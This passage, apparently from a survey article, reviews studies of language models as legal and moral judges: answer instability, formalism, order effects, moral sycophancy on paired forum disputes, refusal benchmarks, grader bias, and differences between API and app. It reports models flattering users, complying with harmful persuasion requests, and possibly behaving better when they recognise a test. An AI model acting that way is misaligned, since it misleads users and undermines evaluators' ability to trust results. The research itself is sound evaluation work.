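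Only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models. If instability were independent across models, about 11.5 would be expected (500 × 0.106 × 0.430 × 0.504). The researchers conclude that most instability is specific to each model, and the low correlations between the models' stability scores (0.12 to 0.18) support this conclusion. Still, 24 is nearly half of the 53 questions that were unstable for Claude, so some cases seem to be hard for every model.

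A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. In one case about commercial speech, some answers upheld a restriction and others struck it down because they differed on whether it went further than necessary to serve the state's interest. A lawyer who saw only one of these answers would have had no reason to suspect that the model could just as easily have given the opposite one.

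The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. OpenAI had fixed its temperature at 1, which should make answers vary more, but o1 was unstable on only 28% of the questions (±12 points). It was probably more stable than GPT-4o at temperature 0. Hosted models can vary even at temperature 0 for technical reasons, and outsiders can't tell which reasons applied here. All four models are now outdated, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

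### A war-crimes appeal

Repeating a case shows whether a model decides it consistently, but not what the decision depends on. To find that out, researchers change a detail of the case, as psychologists do with moral vignettes. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes each to decide a lightly edited appeal from an international tribunal. They varied a precedent, and also legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic. These facts influenced the judges but the precedent did not, although law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

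Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. They count 31 judges in the original, not 32. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech trade-press report, the model received the facts, the legal materials and a summary of the earlier decisions, and had to affirm or reverse the ruling. GPT-4o did what the law professors had expected of the judges. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as had been the case with law students. Posner and Saran tried several prompts meant to make it decide more like a judge, but none worked.

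They describe GPT-4o as a formalist. Legal formalism is the view that judges decide, or should decide, by applying the law to the facts. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to fairness, policy and the people in front of them. The label fits the result, but following the precedent wasn't clearly the better legal answer. Spamann and Kloehn themselves called the precedent weak, and a good lawyer may have reason to give a weak precedent little weight. The human sample is also small, with about eight judges for each of the four versions of the case.

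The result for this appeal comes from a single OpenAI model. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. People balanced law and justice under either instruction.

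A model that sets the law aside as soon as someone asks for justice is not consistently formalist, and its formalism may come largely from taking the instruction literally. Katz and Zamir reduced this formalism somewhat by asking the models to consider sympathy for the litigants or to predict what a judge would decide. The models remained much more rigid than people, however, and asking them for reasons or showing them precedents made little difference.

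### Which state's law applies

In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used a more ordinary dispute, a car accident case from *Law Matters* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022). Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide it. The accident happens in either Kansas or Nebraska, both parties live in the other state, and the judge has to choose which state's law governs the claim.

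Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a rule to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both parties live. They also varied which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case with seven or eight judges for each. They found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no evidence that sympathy did.

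Computertrends gives the share of decisions that followed the law for each model in the follow-up:

| Decision-maker | Weights | Followed the law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 92% |
| o4-mini | Closed | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed | 50% |
| Federal judges | | 52% |

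The top four models can all reason at length before they answer, while the other three answer directly. This difference probably explains more of the ranking than whether the weights are open, since the open-weight Maverick did better than the closed GPT-4.1.

A model can score 50% without guessing. One that always applied the law of the place of the accident would score exactly 50%, because it would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case. A model that always chose Kansas would also score 50%. The judges' 52% is ambiguous in the same way. Spamann and Klerman (2023), summarising their experiment, write that judges who should have applied South Dakota's standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead. Some of the judges were therefore applying a principle consistently, though it was the wrong one for that court.

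*Silicon Formalism* also breaks the results down by version, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French trade-press account. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard, though the difference could be due to chance. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the rule always pointed to the place of the accident and the standard always pointed to the parties' home. Judges might have preferred rules to standards, or one place to the other. In two of the eight versions, every judge followed the law, as GPT-5 did.

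GPT-5 showed no effect of sympathy either. But it followed the law in every run, whichever party was sympathetic, so the case was too easy for it to reveal a weaker influence, which could change the decision only in a closer case. The experiment had also been in print since 2022, so GPT-5's training data may have included it or discussions of it.

### When the last evidence counts most

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of evidence affects a model's judgement of guilt. The study used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. About 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training, had already rated the defendants from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

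Order shouldn't matter if the evidence is the same. In Bayesian terms, a judge starts with some odds of guilt and multiplies them by the strength of each new piece of evidence. Suppose the odds start even, one passage quadruples them, and the other, given the first, halves them. The result is 1 × 4 × ½, or 2 to 1. Reading the passages in the opposite order must also give 2 to 1.

The experiment also varied whether the judge gave a provisional rating after the first passage. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each completed 720 trials, with instructions translated into English but otherwise close to those given to people. The table shows the average final ratings.

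| | Innocence last, one rating | Innocence last, provisional rating first | Guilt last, one rating | Guilt last, provisional rating first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |

People and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last. Averaged over the two procedures, the difference was about 1.3 points for people, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2.

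In people, giving a provisional rating strengthened the effect of whatever evidence came last, lowering the final rating of guilt when that evidence pointed to innocence and raising it when it pointed to guilt. GPT-4o gave higher final ratings after a provisional one in either order, while GPT-5.2 did so mainly when the incriminating passage came last. Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may anchor on its own earlier number, which would matter to anyone building a system that screens a file in stages. To test this, they would need another control, such as an unrelated question halfway through.

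The team tried to remove these effects by changing the system prompt. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully cut the order effect by 0.32 points but didn't eliminate it. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating made the effect 0.39 points larger. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 hardly changed the average ratings.

The experiment tested only two OpenAI models, so it doesn't show whether Claude, Gemini or an open-weight model would do the same. The prompt also required a number with no other text, so the results are little evidence of what either model would conclude after writing out an analysis. The habit of giving more weight to the last point may come from ordinary prose, where the last point is often the conclusion and a reader who assumes the writer chose the order for a reason might reasonably give it more weight. In this experiment the order was random,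 so it gave the models no reason to favour the last point.

### Doctrine, judges and consistency as rival standards

Bessis and colleagues' table would rank GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 differently depending on how researchers define success. GPT-4o's order effect was closer to the human one, so it would rank above GPT-5.2 if models were scored by their resemblance to people. Scoring them on whether they give the same answer to the same evidence would reverse the ranking. Consistency is the better measure here, because the order effect is a fault in human judgement.

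Agreement with doctrine is the easiest standard to apply when a legal question has a known answer. LegalBench is a collection of tasks with known answers. On Vals AI's *legal bench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was 102nd with 79.0% and Llama 4 Maverick was 108th with 77.8%. Scores this close don't distinguish models well, and tasks with known answers may miss what lawyers care about.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) illustrates the second problem, using the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the much smaller Polish model Bielik-11B scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice test, while the examiners expected more than 90%. The examiners, who were experienced adjudicators, were harsher about the models' legal writing. They found "cardinal errors" of legal logic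 and procedure, and one of them remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". A multiple-choice score would not have revealed this weakness. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Scoring a model by its agreement with judges can give a very different result from scoring it by legal doctrine. In the choice-of-law experiment, GPT-5 followed the law in every decision and judges did so in 52% of theirs, so a randomly chosen judge would have agreed with GPT-5 only about half the time.

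Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also compared their models with the courts, counting the party that won the real appeal as the right answer. GPT-4o agreed with the court in 53.9% of runs, Claude in 52.9% and Gemini in 46.4%. They report a margin of error of about one point and conclude that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance. But they calculated that margin as if all 10,000 runs were independent, when there were only 500 cases. Calculated by case, the margin is closer to four points, and none of the three models clearly differs from chance.

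The models agreed with each other much more often, in 70–79% of comparisons. The researchers suggest that similar training may explain this, or that o1's summaries may have favoured one side in some cases. In either case, a lawyer who got the same answer from a second model would have less reason to trust that answer than they might think.

A system that decides disputes should at least be consistent, but a consistent system may still do badly on the other two standards. Claude gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 89% of the questions and GPT-4o on only 57%, yet they agreed with the courts almost equally often. A model that gives stable answers on a fixed summary might also change its answer if given a better-argued brief for the other side.

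Katz and Zamir found that models vary less than people, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found them unstable on up to half of the appeals. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Katz and Zamir compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread among many people. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compared a model's repeated answers to the same appeal, using cases they had chosen because judges disagreed. A fair human comparison for their test would give a judge the same appeal again after the judge had forgotten it.

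For the same reason, GPT-5's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle split decisions. The choice-of-law problem had settled facts and one accepted answer in each state. Even South Dakota's standard, under which courts normally weigh several connections, had a single correct result because the experimenters assigned it one. In the appeals, doctrine had already supported two reasoned opinions with opposite outcomes. A model can apply every clear rule correctly and still have little to guide it when a case depends on whether a restriction was "necessary".

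### Whether judges are right to depart from the rule

*Silicon Formalism* counts every departure from the law as an error, but Posner and Saran conclude, as Computertrends reports, that this apparent weakness of human judges is really a strength. Legislators and earlier courts write rules without foreseeing every case, and a judge who notices that a rule would produce an unjust result can avoid it. Standards are even meant to give judges this discretion, so what looks like inconsistency may be what the law intended. In his lecture Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", pointing out that they apply rules as rigidly as the models do.

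He attributes the models' rigidity to their training text. Judicial opinions give the official reasons for a decision, and a judge moved by sympathy or policy may not write that down. A model trained on opinions therefore learns how judges justify decisions, which may differ from how they reach them. This explanation is plausible, but Katz and Zamir's results complicate it. Their models readily abandoned the rules when told to pursue justice, but failed to weigh rules and justice together.

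The argument for departing from rules is sound in principle, but neither experiment supports it well. In the war-crimes appeal, the judges responded to characteristics of the defendant that the experimenters had chosen because they were legally irrelevant. An unsympathetic defendant with the same legal case could fairly call this unequal treatment, even if some people would call it mercy. In the choice-of-law case, sympathy had no detectable effect, so the judges weren't bending the law to help the more deserving party. Many seem to have fallen back on the place-of-accident rule, and the University of Chicago Law School reports that some made plain factual or legal mistakes. To show that departures improve justice, a study would need to include cases where most people consider the rule's result wrong, and check whether judges depart from the rule in those cases and follow it in others.

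One judge's odd decision affects the parties and may be reversed on appeal. But if many courts consulted the same model, a leaning such as GPT-4o's tendency to find more guilt after a provisional rating would affect all of their cases in the same direction. Bessis and colleagues raise this risk. It also applies to consistent rule-following, since a model that always follows a rule will follow it even in cases where the rule gives a bad result.

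Posner would keep people in charge of close cases in particular. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he would rather have a person make what amounts to a coin toss in such a case, because others could then dispute the result. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recount that Virginia's Supreme Court permanently removed a judge, James Shull, who had settled a hard custody dispute with an actual coin toss. The court could remove him because it knew what he had done, whereas a party who receives one well-reasoned answer from an unstable model can't see that the next run might have gone the other way.

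## Free advice, real conversations and stated reasons

A chat model usually receives only one side of a quarrel, whereas a court hears both, and the user may want advice more than a verdict. Researchers who study that advice get closer to ordinary use, but they have to interpret long replies, often by using other models.

### The same quarrel from both sides

A model may side with whoever is talking to it. To measure this, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, took 1,591 posts from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum whose writers the forum had judged not to be at fault. GPT-4o retold each story from the other party's side. The tested model then judged each version separately and had to answer with the forum's label for "at fault" or "not at fault". The team calls it moral sycophancy when a model clears both narrators:

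moral sycophancy = (pairs in which the model clears both narrators) ÷ (all pairs)

In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, so this pair added nothing to its score. GPT-4o cleared them both. In free-form replies that the team collected to the same posts, Gemini told the mother that her words were deeply hurtful, while GPT-4o began by reassuring her that she wasn't alone in feeling frustrated.

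The table gives the rates for all 11 models. The last two columns, which come from the free replies, show how often a model validated both narrators' feelings or views and how often it accepted both descriptions of the situation without questioning them.

| Model | Weights | Cleared both | Validated both | Accepted both accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 15% | 44% | 59% |
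| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Closed | 15% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 22% | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 40% | 69% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 49% | 72% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 56% | 64% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 62% | 81% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 65% | 56% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 67% | 57% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Open | 67% | 51% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | Open | 68% | 64% | 80% |

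These models are now outdated. Klem and Peters repeated the label test on 1,000 of the pairs with newer models in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026). Through the API at default settings, Gemini 3 Flash cleared both narrators in 11% of pairs, ChatGPT-5.3 in 20%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 22%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning turned off, in 82%. The companies' apps gave different rates. Newer models are therefore not consistently better on this measure.

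A model can score low on the label test and still give very accommodating advice. GPT-5 cleared both narrators in only 22% of pairs, yet in its free replies it accepted both accounts 81% of the time. This isn't always a fault, since a model that hears one account has little to check it against, and both people in a quarrel can have understandable feelings. But when someone asked GPT-5 for advice, it would often have left their version of events unchallenged, which the label test alone would not show.

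### What clearing both narrators means

Klem and Peters argue that favouring both opposing users requires inconsistent moral judgements, but one of their examples makes this doubtful. A 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry with a mother who went out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for a "much-needed night" with colleagues. It is consistent to answer no to both questions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva let models answer that no one was to blame, but Klem and Peters allow only two labels.

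The retelling can also change the facts. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project, Wang (2026) checked the rewritten posts and found that 52% had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but it remained substantial. Wang also found a lower rate for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 (49%) than for V3 (66%).

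General leniency would also raise the score. Suppose a model ignores the story and answers "not at fault" at random 70% of the time. It will clear both narrators in 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of pairs, even though it has no tendency to flatter the user. A model that blames everyone will score zero, although it also ignores the story. Researchers can reveal both habits by also reporting how often a model blames both narrators.

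Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by rewriting the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer the person in the story. GPT-4o then validated both sides in 29% of pairs, down from 69%, but still cleared both in 35%, down from 40%. Llama 3.3 70B validated both sides in 4% of pairs, down from 57%, but cleared both in 68%, compared with 67% before. If the models had cleared both parties mainly to please the user, they should have done so much less often after the rewrite. Much of this behaviour probably comes from leniency, or from the stories still being slanted towards the person at their centre.

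The free replies give better evidence of flattery. On 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, the models protected the writer's self-image more often than the top-voted human comments, by an average of 46 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because the forum rewards blunt comments that few people would make to a friend. Flattery still matters because it can affect users. Cheng and colleagues cite their related work, published in *Science* in 2026, in which people became less willing to take responsibility and apologise after a model validated their actions.

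Telling a dispute from both sides would work equally well for testing legal advice. A landlord and a tenant could each describe the same argument over a deposit and ask who is entitled to the money. The two answers should be compatible unless the accounts differ on a legally relevant fact.

### Requests that a model can refuse

Philosophy Bench (2026), by Benedict Brady, gives the model a request that raises an ethical problem, and the model has to act on it or refuse rather than offer an opinion. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes two of the 100 scenarios. In one, a head of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. In the other, a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. Three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, decide by majority vote whether a response leans towards duty (deontological) or towards the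 best outcome (consequentialist).

Recent Claude models were the most deontological, and Opus 4.7 carried out only 24% of the requests that would break a duty. The Claude models stood out most on honesty, often refusing a task rather than deceiving anyone. Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist and did things other models refused to do. OpenAI's GPT-5 family made the fewest outright mistakes, at 12.8%, but rarely used moral language and relied heavily on what the user wanted. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed most when the system prompt told it to favour duties or outcomes.

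"Consequentialist" seems the wrong word for Grok's behaviour. A consequentialist would refuse to hand over customer data if the likely harm outweighed the benefit, but a model that does whatever it is told need not weigh either. The Decoder also calls Grok obedient. Refusals are ambiguous too, because a model may decline to help with the cancer study out of respect for a duty, because research rules forbid it, or because its training made it cautious about anything medical. The result is more useful as a record of which requests each model carried out.

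The ranking of developers also depends on the request. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to write persuasive material on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. GPT's deference to users in Philosophy Bench therefore doesn't mean it will comply with every request.

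### When models grade models

All three graders in Philosophy Bench belong to model families that the benchmark also tests, while xAI, the developer of Grok, has no grader. A grader might favour its own family because it recognises the style or shares the family's view of what counts as a breach. Majority voting limits the effect of one biased grader, which can change a result only when the other two disagree. If they disagreed on 10% of responses, a grader that always favoured its own family could move that family's score by at most 10 points. Voting doesn't correct a bias that all three graders share. Favouritism matters more for the error rate, where lower is better, than for the scale from duty to outcomes, where it isn't obvious which end a biased grader would favour.

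*MORU*, a benchmark of moral reasoning under uncertainty, used small models from OpenAI and Google as graders and averaged their scores. GPT-5.2 came first with 84.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 last with 67.6. Bias towards models from the graders' own companies may have widened this gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If the Google grader was unbiased, the OpenAI grader would have had to inflate GPT-5.2's lead by about 34 points to create the whole gap of 16.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 also came third, although neither grader was a DeepSeek model.

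Graders can also misread replies from every family. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the free replies and checked it against three expert annotators on 450 examples. GPT-4o matched the annotators' majority label at least 83% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.65. Klem and Peters gave GPT-4o the same scoring instructions but found much weaker agreement on 100 replies from newer models, with a kappa of only 0.19 to 0.34 between GPT-4o and either of their two annotators. The annotators judged that 31% and 36% of the replies accepted the user's framing uncritically, while GPT-4o labelled 53% that way.

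The annotators in the second study also agreed less with each other (0.36 to 0.62), perhaps because Cheng and colleagues' annotators had first discussed their disagreements in a pilot round. The category itself may be vague, so GPT-4o may not account for the whole discrepancy. Either way, the free-reply percentages in the table are less reliable than the column for clearing both narrators, which needs no grader.

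A general accuracy figure cannot show whether a grader is good enough. Bavaresco (2025) compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets and found that the models' reliability varied widely with the property being judged, the annotators' expertise, and whether a person or a model had written the text. A grader that detects refusals well may still be poor at detecting unwarranted reassurance.

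*EigenBench* (2025) spreads the grading across all the models under test so that no single model family controls the result. Two models answer the same scenario, a third judges which answer better fits a written set of principles, and the researchers calculate scores from many such comparisons. When the researchers gave the models different personas, the persona prompt explained most of the variation in scores and the model explained only a small part. Differences between developers may therefore be small compared with the effect of a system prompt. How far Gemini moved in Philosophy Bench is consistent with this.

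### Values in Claude's conversations

Every study discussed so far used scenarios chosen by researchers. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations between people and Claude. The Anthropic team kept the conversations with subjective content and had a Claude model identify the values expressed in the replies, such as honesty or clarity. According to IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, the analysis covered more than 300,000 conversations and produced a list of 3,307 distinct values. Many were practical, like professionalism, and others were ethical, like preventing harm.

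Claude usually supported the values that users brought to the conversation and often repeated them, so someone who wrote about personal growth tended to get a reply about personal growth. Claude strongly resisted in about 3% of the conversations, mostly when people asked for something that broke Anthropic's usage policies, and it then tended to cite honesty or the prevention of harm.

When Claude supports a user's values, it may be being sycophantic or just giving a relevant answer. For example, someone planning a neighbourhood garden has no reason to expect an objection to community building. The study can't distinguish the two because it doesn't show how Claude would have replied if the same person had wanted the opposite. The two-sided test can, but only for invented or adapted disputes. Counting values in replies also reveals little about how a model ranks them when they conflict, since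 most conversations give it no reason to choose between them.

Outsiders can't repeat the study because they have no access to the private conversations. They also can't check whether the Claude model labelled other Claude models' replies correctly, or run the same analysis on ChatGPT and Gemini. Even if every company published such figures, they would be hard to compare. Two companies running the same model would report different values if one's customers mostly wrote code and the other's mostly asked about relationships.

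Some collections of conversations are public, including LMSys and PRISM. Cheng and colleagues took 1,445 advice questions from these two datasets and a third, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one. The preferred replies validated the user more often than the rejected ones (38% against 33%) and were more often indirect (58% against 54%). The gaps are small, but training on many such choices could push a model towards reassurance. Anyone can repeat this analysis, but the people in LMSys and PRISM were using research platforms, so their questions may differ from what people ask a commercial app in private.

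### Marking the reasoning

Like Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts*, MoReBench (2025) looks beyond a model's verdicts. It scores the reasoning itself. In its scenarios, the model either advises a person or acts alone, and experts wrote a separate list of criteria for each scenario. A criterion might require the model to note in its reasoning that a patient hasn't given consent.

According to Scale Labs, a grading model receives the tested model's reasoning trace and the full list of criteria, then decides whether the trace satisfies each one. The benchmark then combines these decisions into a weighted score. For example, if three criteria had weights of 3, 2 and 1, a trace that met only the first two would earn 5 of 6 points, or 83%. Long traces have more chances to mention something on the list, so a second version of the score, MoReBench-Hard, corrects for length.

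Scoring reasoning traces allows for disagreement better than an answer key does, because two traces can reach opposite conclusions and both score well. In another 150 scenarios, models are asked to reason within one of five moral theories, including Kant's ethics and utilitarianism. The leading models of 2025, closed and open-weight, showed only partial ability.

The grader was GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It scored 76.29% on macro-F1, which averages its performance on criteria that a trace satisfies and criteria that the trace doesn't. If the two were equally common and the grader erred equally often on each, about one decision in four would be wrong. Random errors partly cancel out over many criteria, but a bias towards a certain style of writing would not. The models tested also included GPT-oss, so the problem of related graders arises here too. Traces from closed and open-weight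 models are also hard to compare, because some closed models return only a summary of their reasoning.

### Right answers and moral competence

A model's reasoning trace can be well argued and still not show why the model answered as it did. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities, develops this objection. It separates competence from performance and requires a morally competent model to reach appropriate answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

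Their argument begins with what they call the facsimile problem. A model trained on human writing can imitate a moral argument by recalling similar cases or following shortcuts. On familiar cases, its output may be identical to that of real moral reasoning, but on unfamiliar ones a shortcut may fail without warning. Nobody can test every case that a deployed model will face, so a good record on known dilemmas is weak evidence of how it will handle new ones. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the authors works, this question needs an answer before anyone relies on a model to allocate organ transplants.

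Kilov and colleagues found the kind of failure that this argument predicts. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarises their two experiments. On standard vignettes from published collections, models generally did better than people without ethical training, and GPT-4o beat them on four of the five abilities tested. The second experiment used new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided loaded language. Several models did significantly worse than people on these, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at picking out what mattered. In a published vignette, the relevant facts have already been selected, which may be a large part of the work. Lawyers' clients and chat model users don't make that selection in advance. The models in these experiments are outdated, so newer ones may cope better with irrelevant detail.

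Haas and colleagues want tests designed to expose shortcuts. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news report, describes their example of a father who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case superficially resembles incest but raises different moral considerations. A model that condemned it as incest would seem to be reacting to associated words. Another model could object for better reasons, such as pressure within the family or the child's interests, and a test that recorded only the verdict "wrong" would not distinguish the two.

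They also propose changing one relevant detail at a time, as psychologists do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* reports such a test of 22 models. A model could agree with people about the original dilemmas and still respond differently than people did when the details changed.

People have much more experience of how human competence carries over from one situation to another than of how a model's does, which is a reason to examine models more closely than people. It is fair to object that nobody looks inside a judge's head and that a patient may not care why a reliable adviser is reliable, but the reliability still has to be shown. Competence is still difficult to test, because MoReBench and the adversarial cases examine outputs, and a model may have learned to imitate good reasons as well as good answers.

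### Recognising a test, and acting on a verdict

A model may respond differently when a request looks like a moral test. Trolley problems and forum labels are easy to recognise, and a direct question about right and wrong makes the researcher's purpose obvious. In Philosophy Bench, any kind of moral language in the system prompt made Gemini 3.1 Pro refuse more often, including language that favoured outcomes over rules. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, performance dropped when loaded language was removed along with other changes. Neither result proves that a model had identified a test, because mentioning ethics also gives it a reason to be careful. But both suggest that an overtly moral question can produce more scrupulous behaviour than an ordinary request would.

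*HarvestBench* (2026) studies how models behave in a game where they can pay to avoid killing animals, and compares their behaviour when they are and aren't told that they are being evaluated. This comparison measures the effect of telling them, but it can't show how often a model suspects a test without being told, since a model that already suspected one would behave the same way in either case.

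In the game, some models ran over animals even when avoiding them carried no penalty, and models set to think more did not spare animals more often. A question about animal welfare could miss this behaviour, because the same models may well answer that needless killing is wrong. Jung and colleagues similarly found that low scores on their sexism tests did not reliably predict fair reference letters.

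To test whether a model's verdicts predict its conduct, a researcher needs to observe both on the same matter. The researcher could ask the model in one conversation whether an employee may share confidential customer data to meet a sales target, then in another give it access to such data and have a manager demand that the model send it. If the model condemned the disclosure but then sent the data, its verdict would be a poor guide for a company deciding whether to trust it with customer records.

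## The same prompt through the API and through the chat interface

Most of the verdicts described so far came through an API, but most people who ask a chat model about a quarrel or a tenancy use an app. This matters because researchers who sent the same prompts both ways often got different answers. Neither route was always more cautious or more flattering.

### Seven systems tested side by side

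The most careful comparison so far is by Wang and colleagues at Stanford, whose paper appeared in September 2026. They tested seven systems: GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT; Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude; and the Fast and Thinking modes of Gemini 3 Flash.

The team used nine benchmarks. Six test general abilities such as arithmetic, science and common sense. For these, the team used a condensed set of 858 questions instead of the original 28,659, because questions can't be submitted in bulk through a web page as they can through an API. The other three test stereotypes, expert factual knowledge and moral sycophancy (telling both sides of the same quarrel that they are not at fault). For the sycophancy test, the team drew 100 pairs of posts from the Reddit disputes that Cheng and colleagues had retold from the other side.

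Companies update their models often, so answers collected on different days could differ because of an update. To avoid this, the team's program waited until every session was ready and sent each prompt to the API and the app within seconds of each other. It ran every prompt five times, rotating between accounts on the same subscription plan and the same network. Each run started from a new browser profile with memory and chat history switched off. The team also disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's app had no switch for web search, so the prompts asked Gemini not to search, both in the app and through the API. The same program then scored both sets of answers, after removing formatting and buttons from the app's replies.

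Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they started a new chat for each question. They write in the main text that they always did, but in an appendix that they asked the stereotype questions one after another in the same chat, so later questions came with a history. When they repeated the stereotype benchmark with a new chat for each question, Claude Haiku's score fell from 84.0% to 83.1% and GPT-5.3 Instant's from 93.9% to 93.7%, so the history probably made little difference.

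All seven systems scored lower in the app than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). They were also less consistent in the app, with test-retest agreement of 94.8% compared with 96.9% through the API.

The team then ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once by API score and once by app score. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.07 for arithmetic to 0.96 for two other benchmarks. The low values come mostly from easy tests on which every system scored nearly the same, so a shift of a point or two could reorder the systems. With only seven systems, each correlation is also imprecise. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in a ranking, but a system with a large lead through the API may well lead in the app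 too.

### The widest gap was on moral dilemmas

The API's lead averaged 11.9 points on the Reddit disputes and 2.4 points on the other eight benchmarks. The table shows how often each system cleared both narrators. The last column comes from a follow-up test in which the team added a system prompt to the API requests.

| System | API | Chat interface | API with added system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
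| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32.4% | 29.4% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15.2% | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.4% | 55.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 33.8% | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.8% | 31.9% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14.2% | 33.2% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13.4% | 21.2% | Not tested |

Wang and colleagues report the opposite score, the share of pairs in which the system did *not* clear both narrators. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6 through the API and 44.2 in the app. This 28.4-point gap was the largest in the study, and far too large to come from ordinary variation between runs.

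The score measures how well a model resists siding with both narrators, not whether its moral judgements are correct. A model that blames everyone also gets a perfect score, so the higher scores through the API could mean that the models flattered people less, or only that they were harsher.

The difference matters to users, whatever its cause. In more than half of these quarrels, Haiku's app would have told both parties, if each had asked, that they weren't at fault. A researcher who used only the API would have put the figure at about a quarter.

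The systems' ranking changed too. GPT-5.3 Instant was the most sycophantic of the seven through the API but fifth in the apps. Wang and colleagues advise against using their data to compare providers, because they had Enterprise accounts for ChatGPT and individual paid plans for Claude and Gemini.

They describe switching between the API and the chat interface as having about as much effect as changing the model version. On the moral disputes, changing the version had the larger effect for ChatGPT. Through the API, GPT-5.4 with reasoning off scored 14.4 points better than GPT-5.3 Instant, while GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 9.2 points worse in the app than through the API.

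### Trying to reproduce the app through the API

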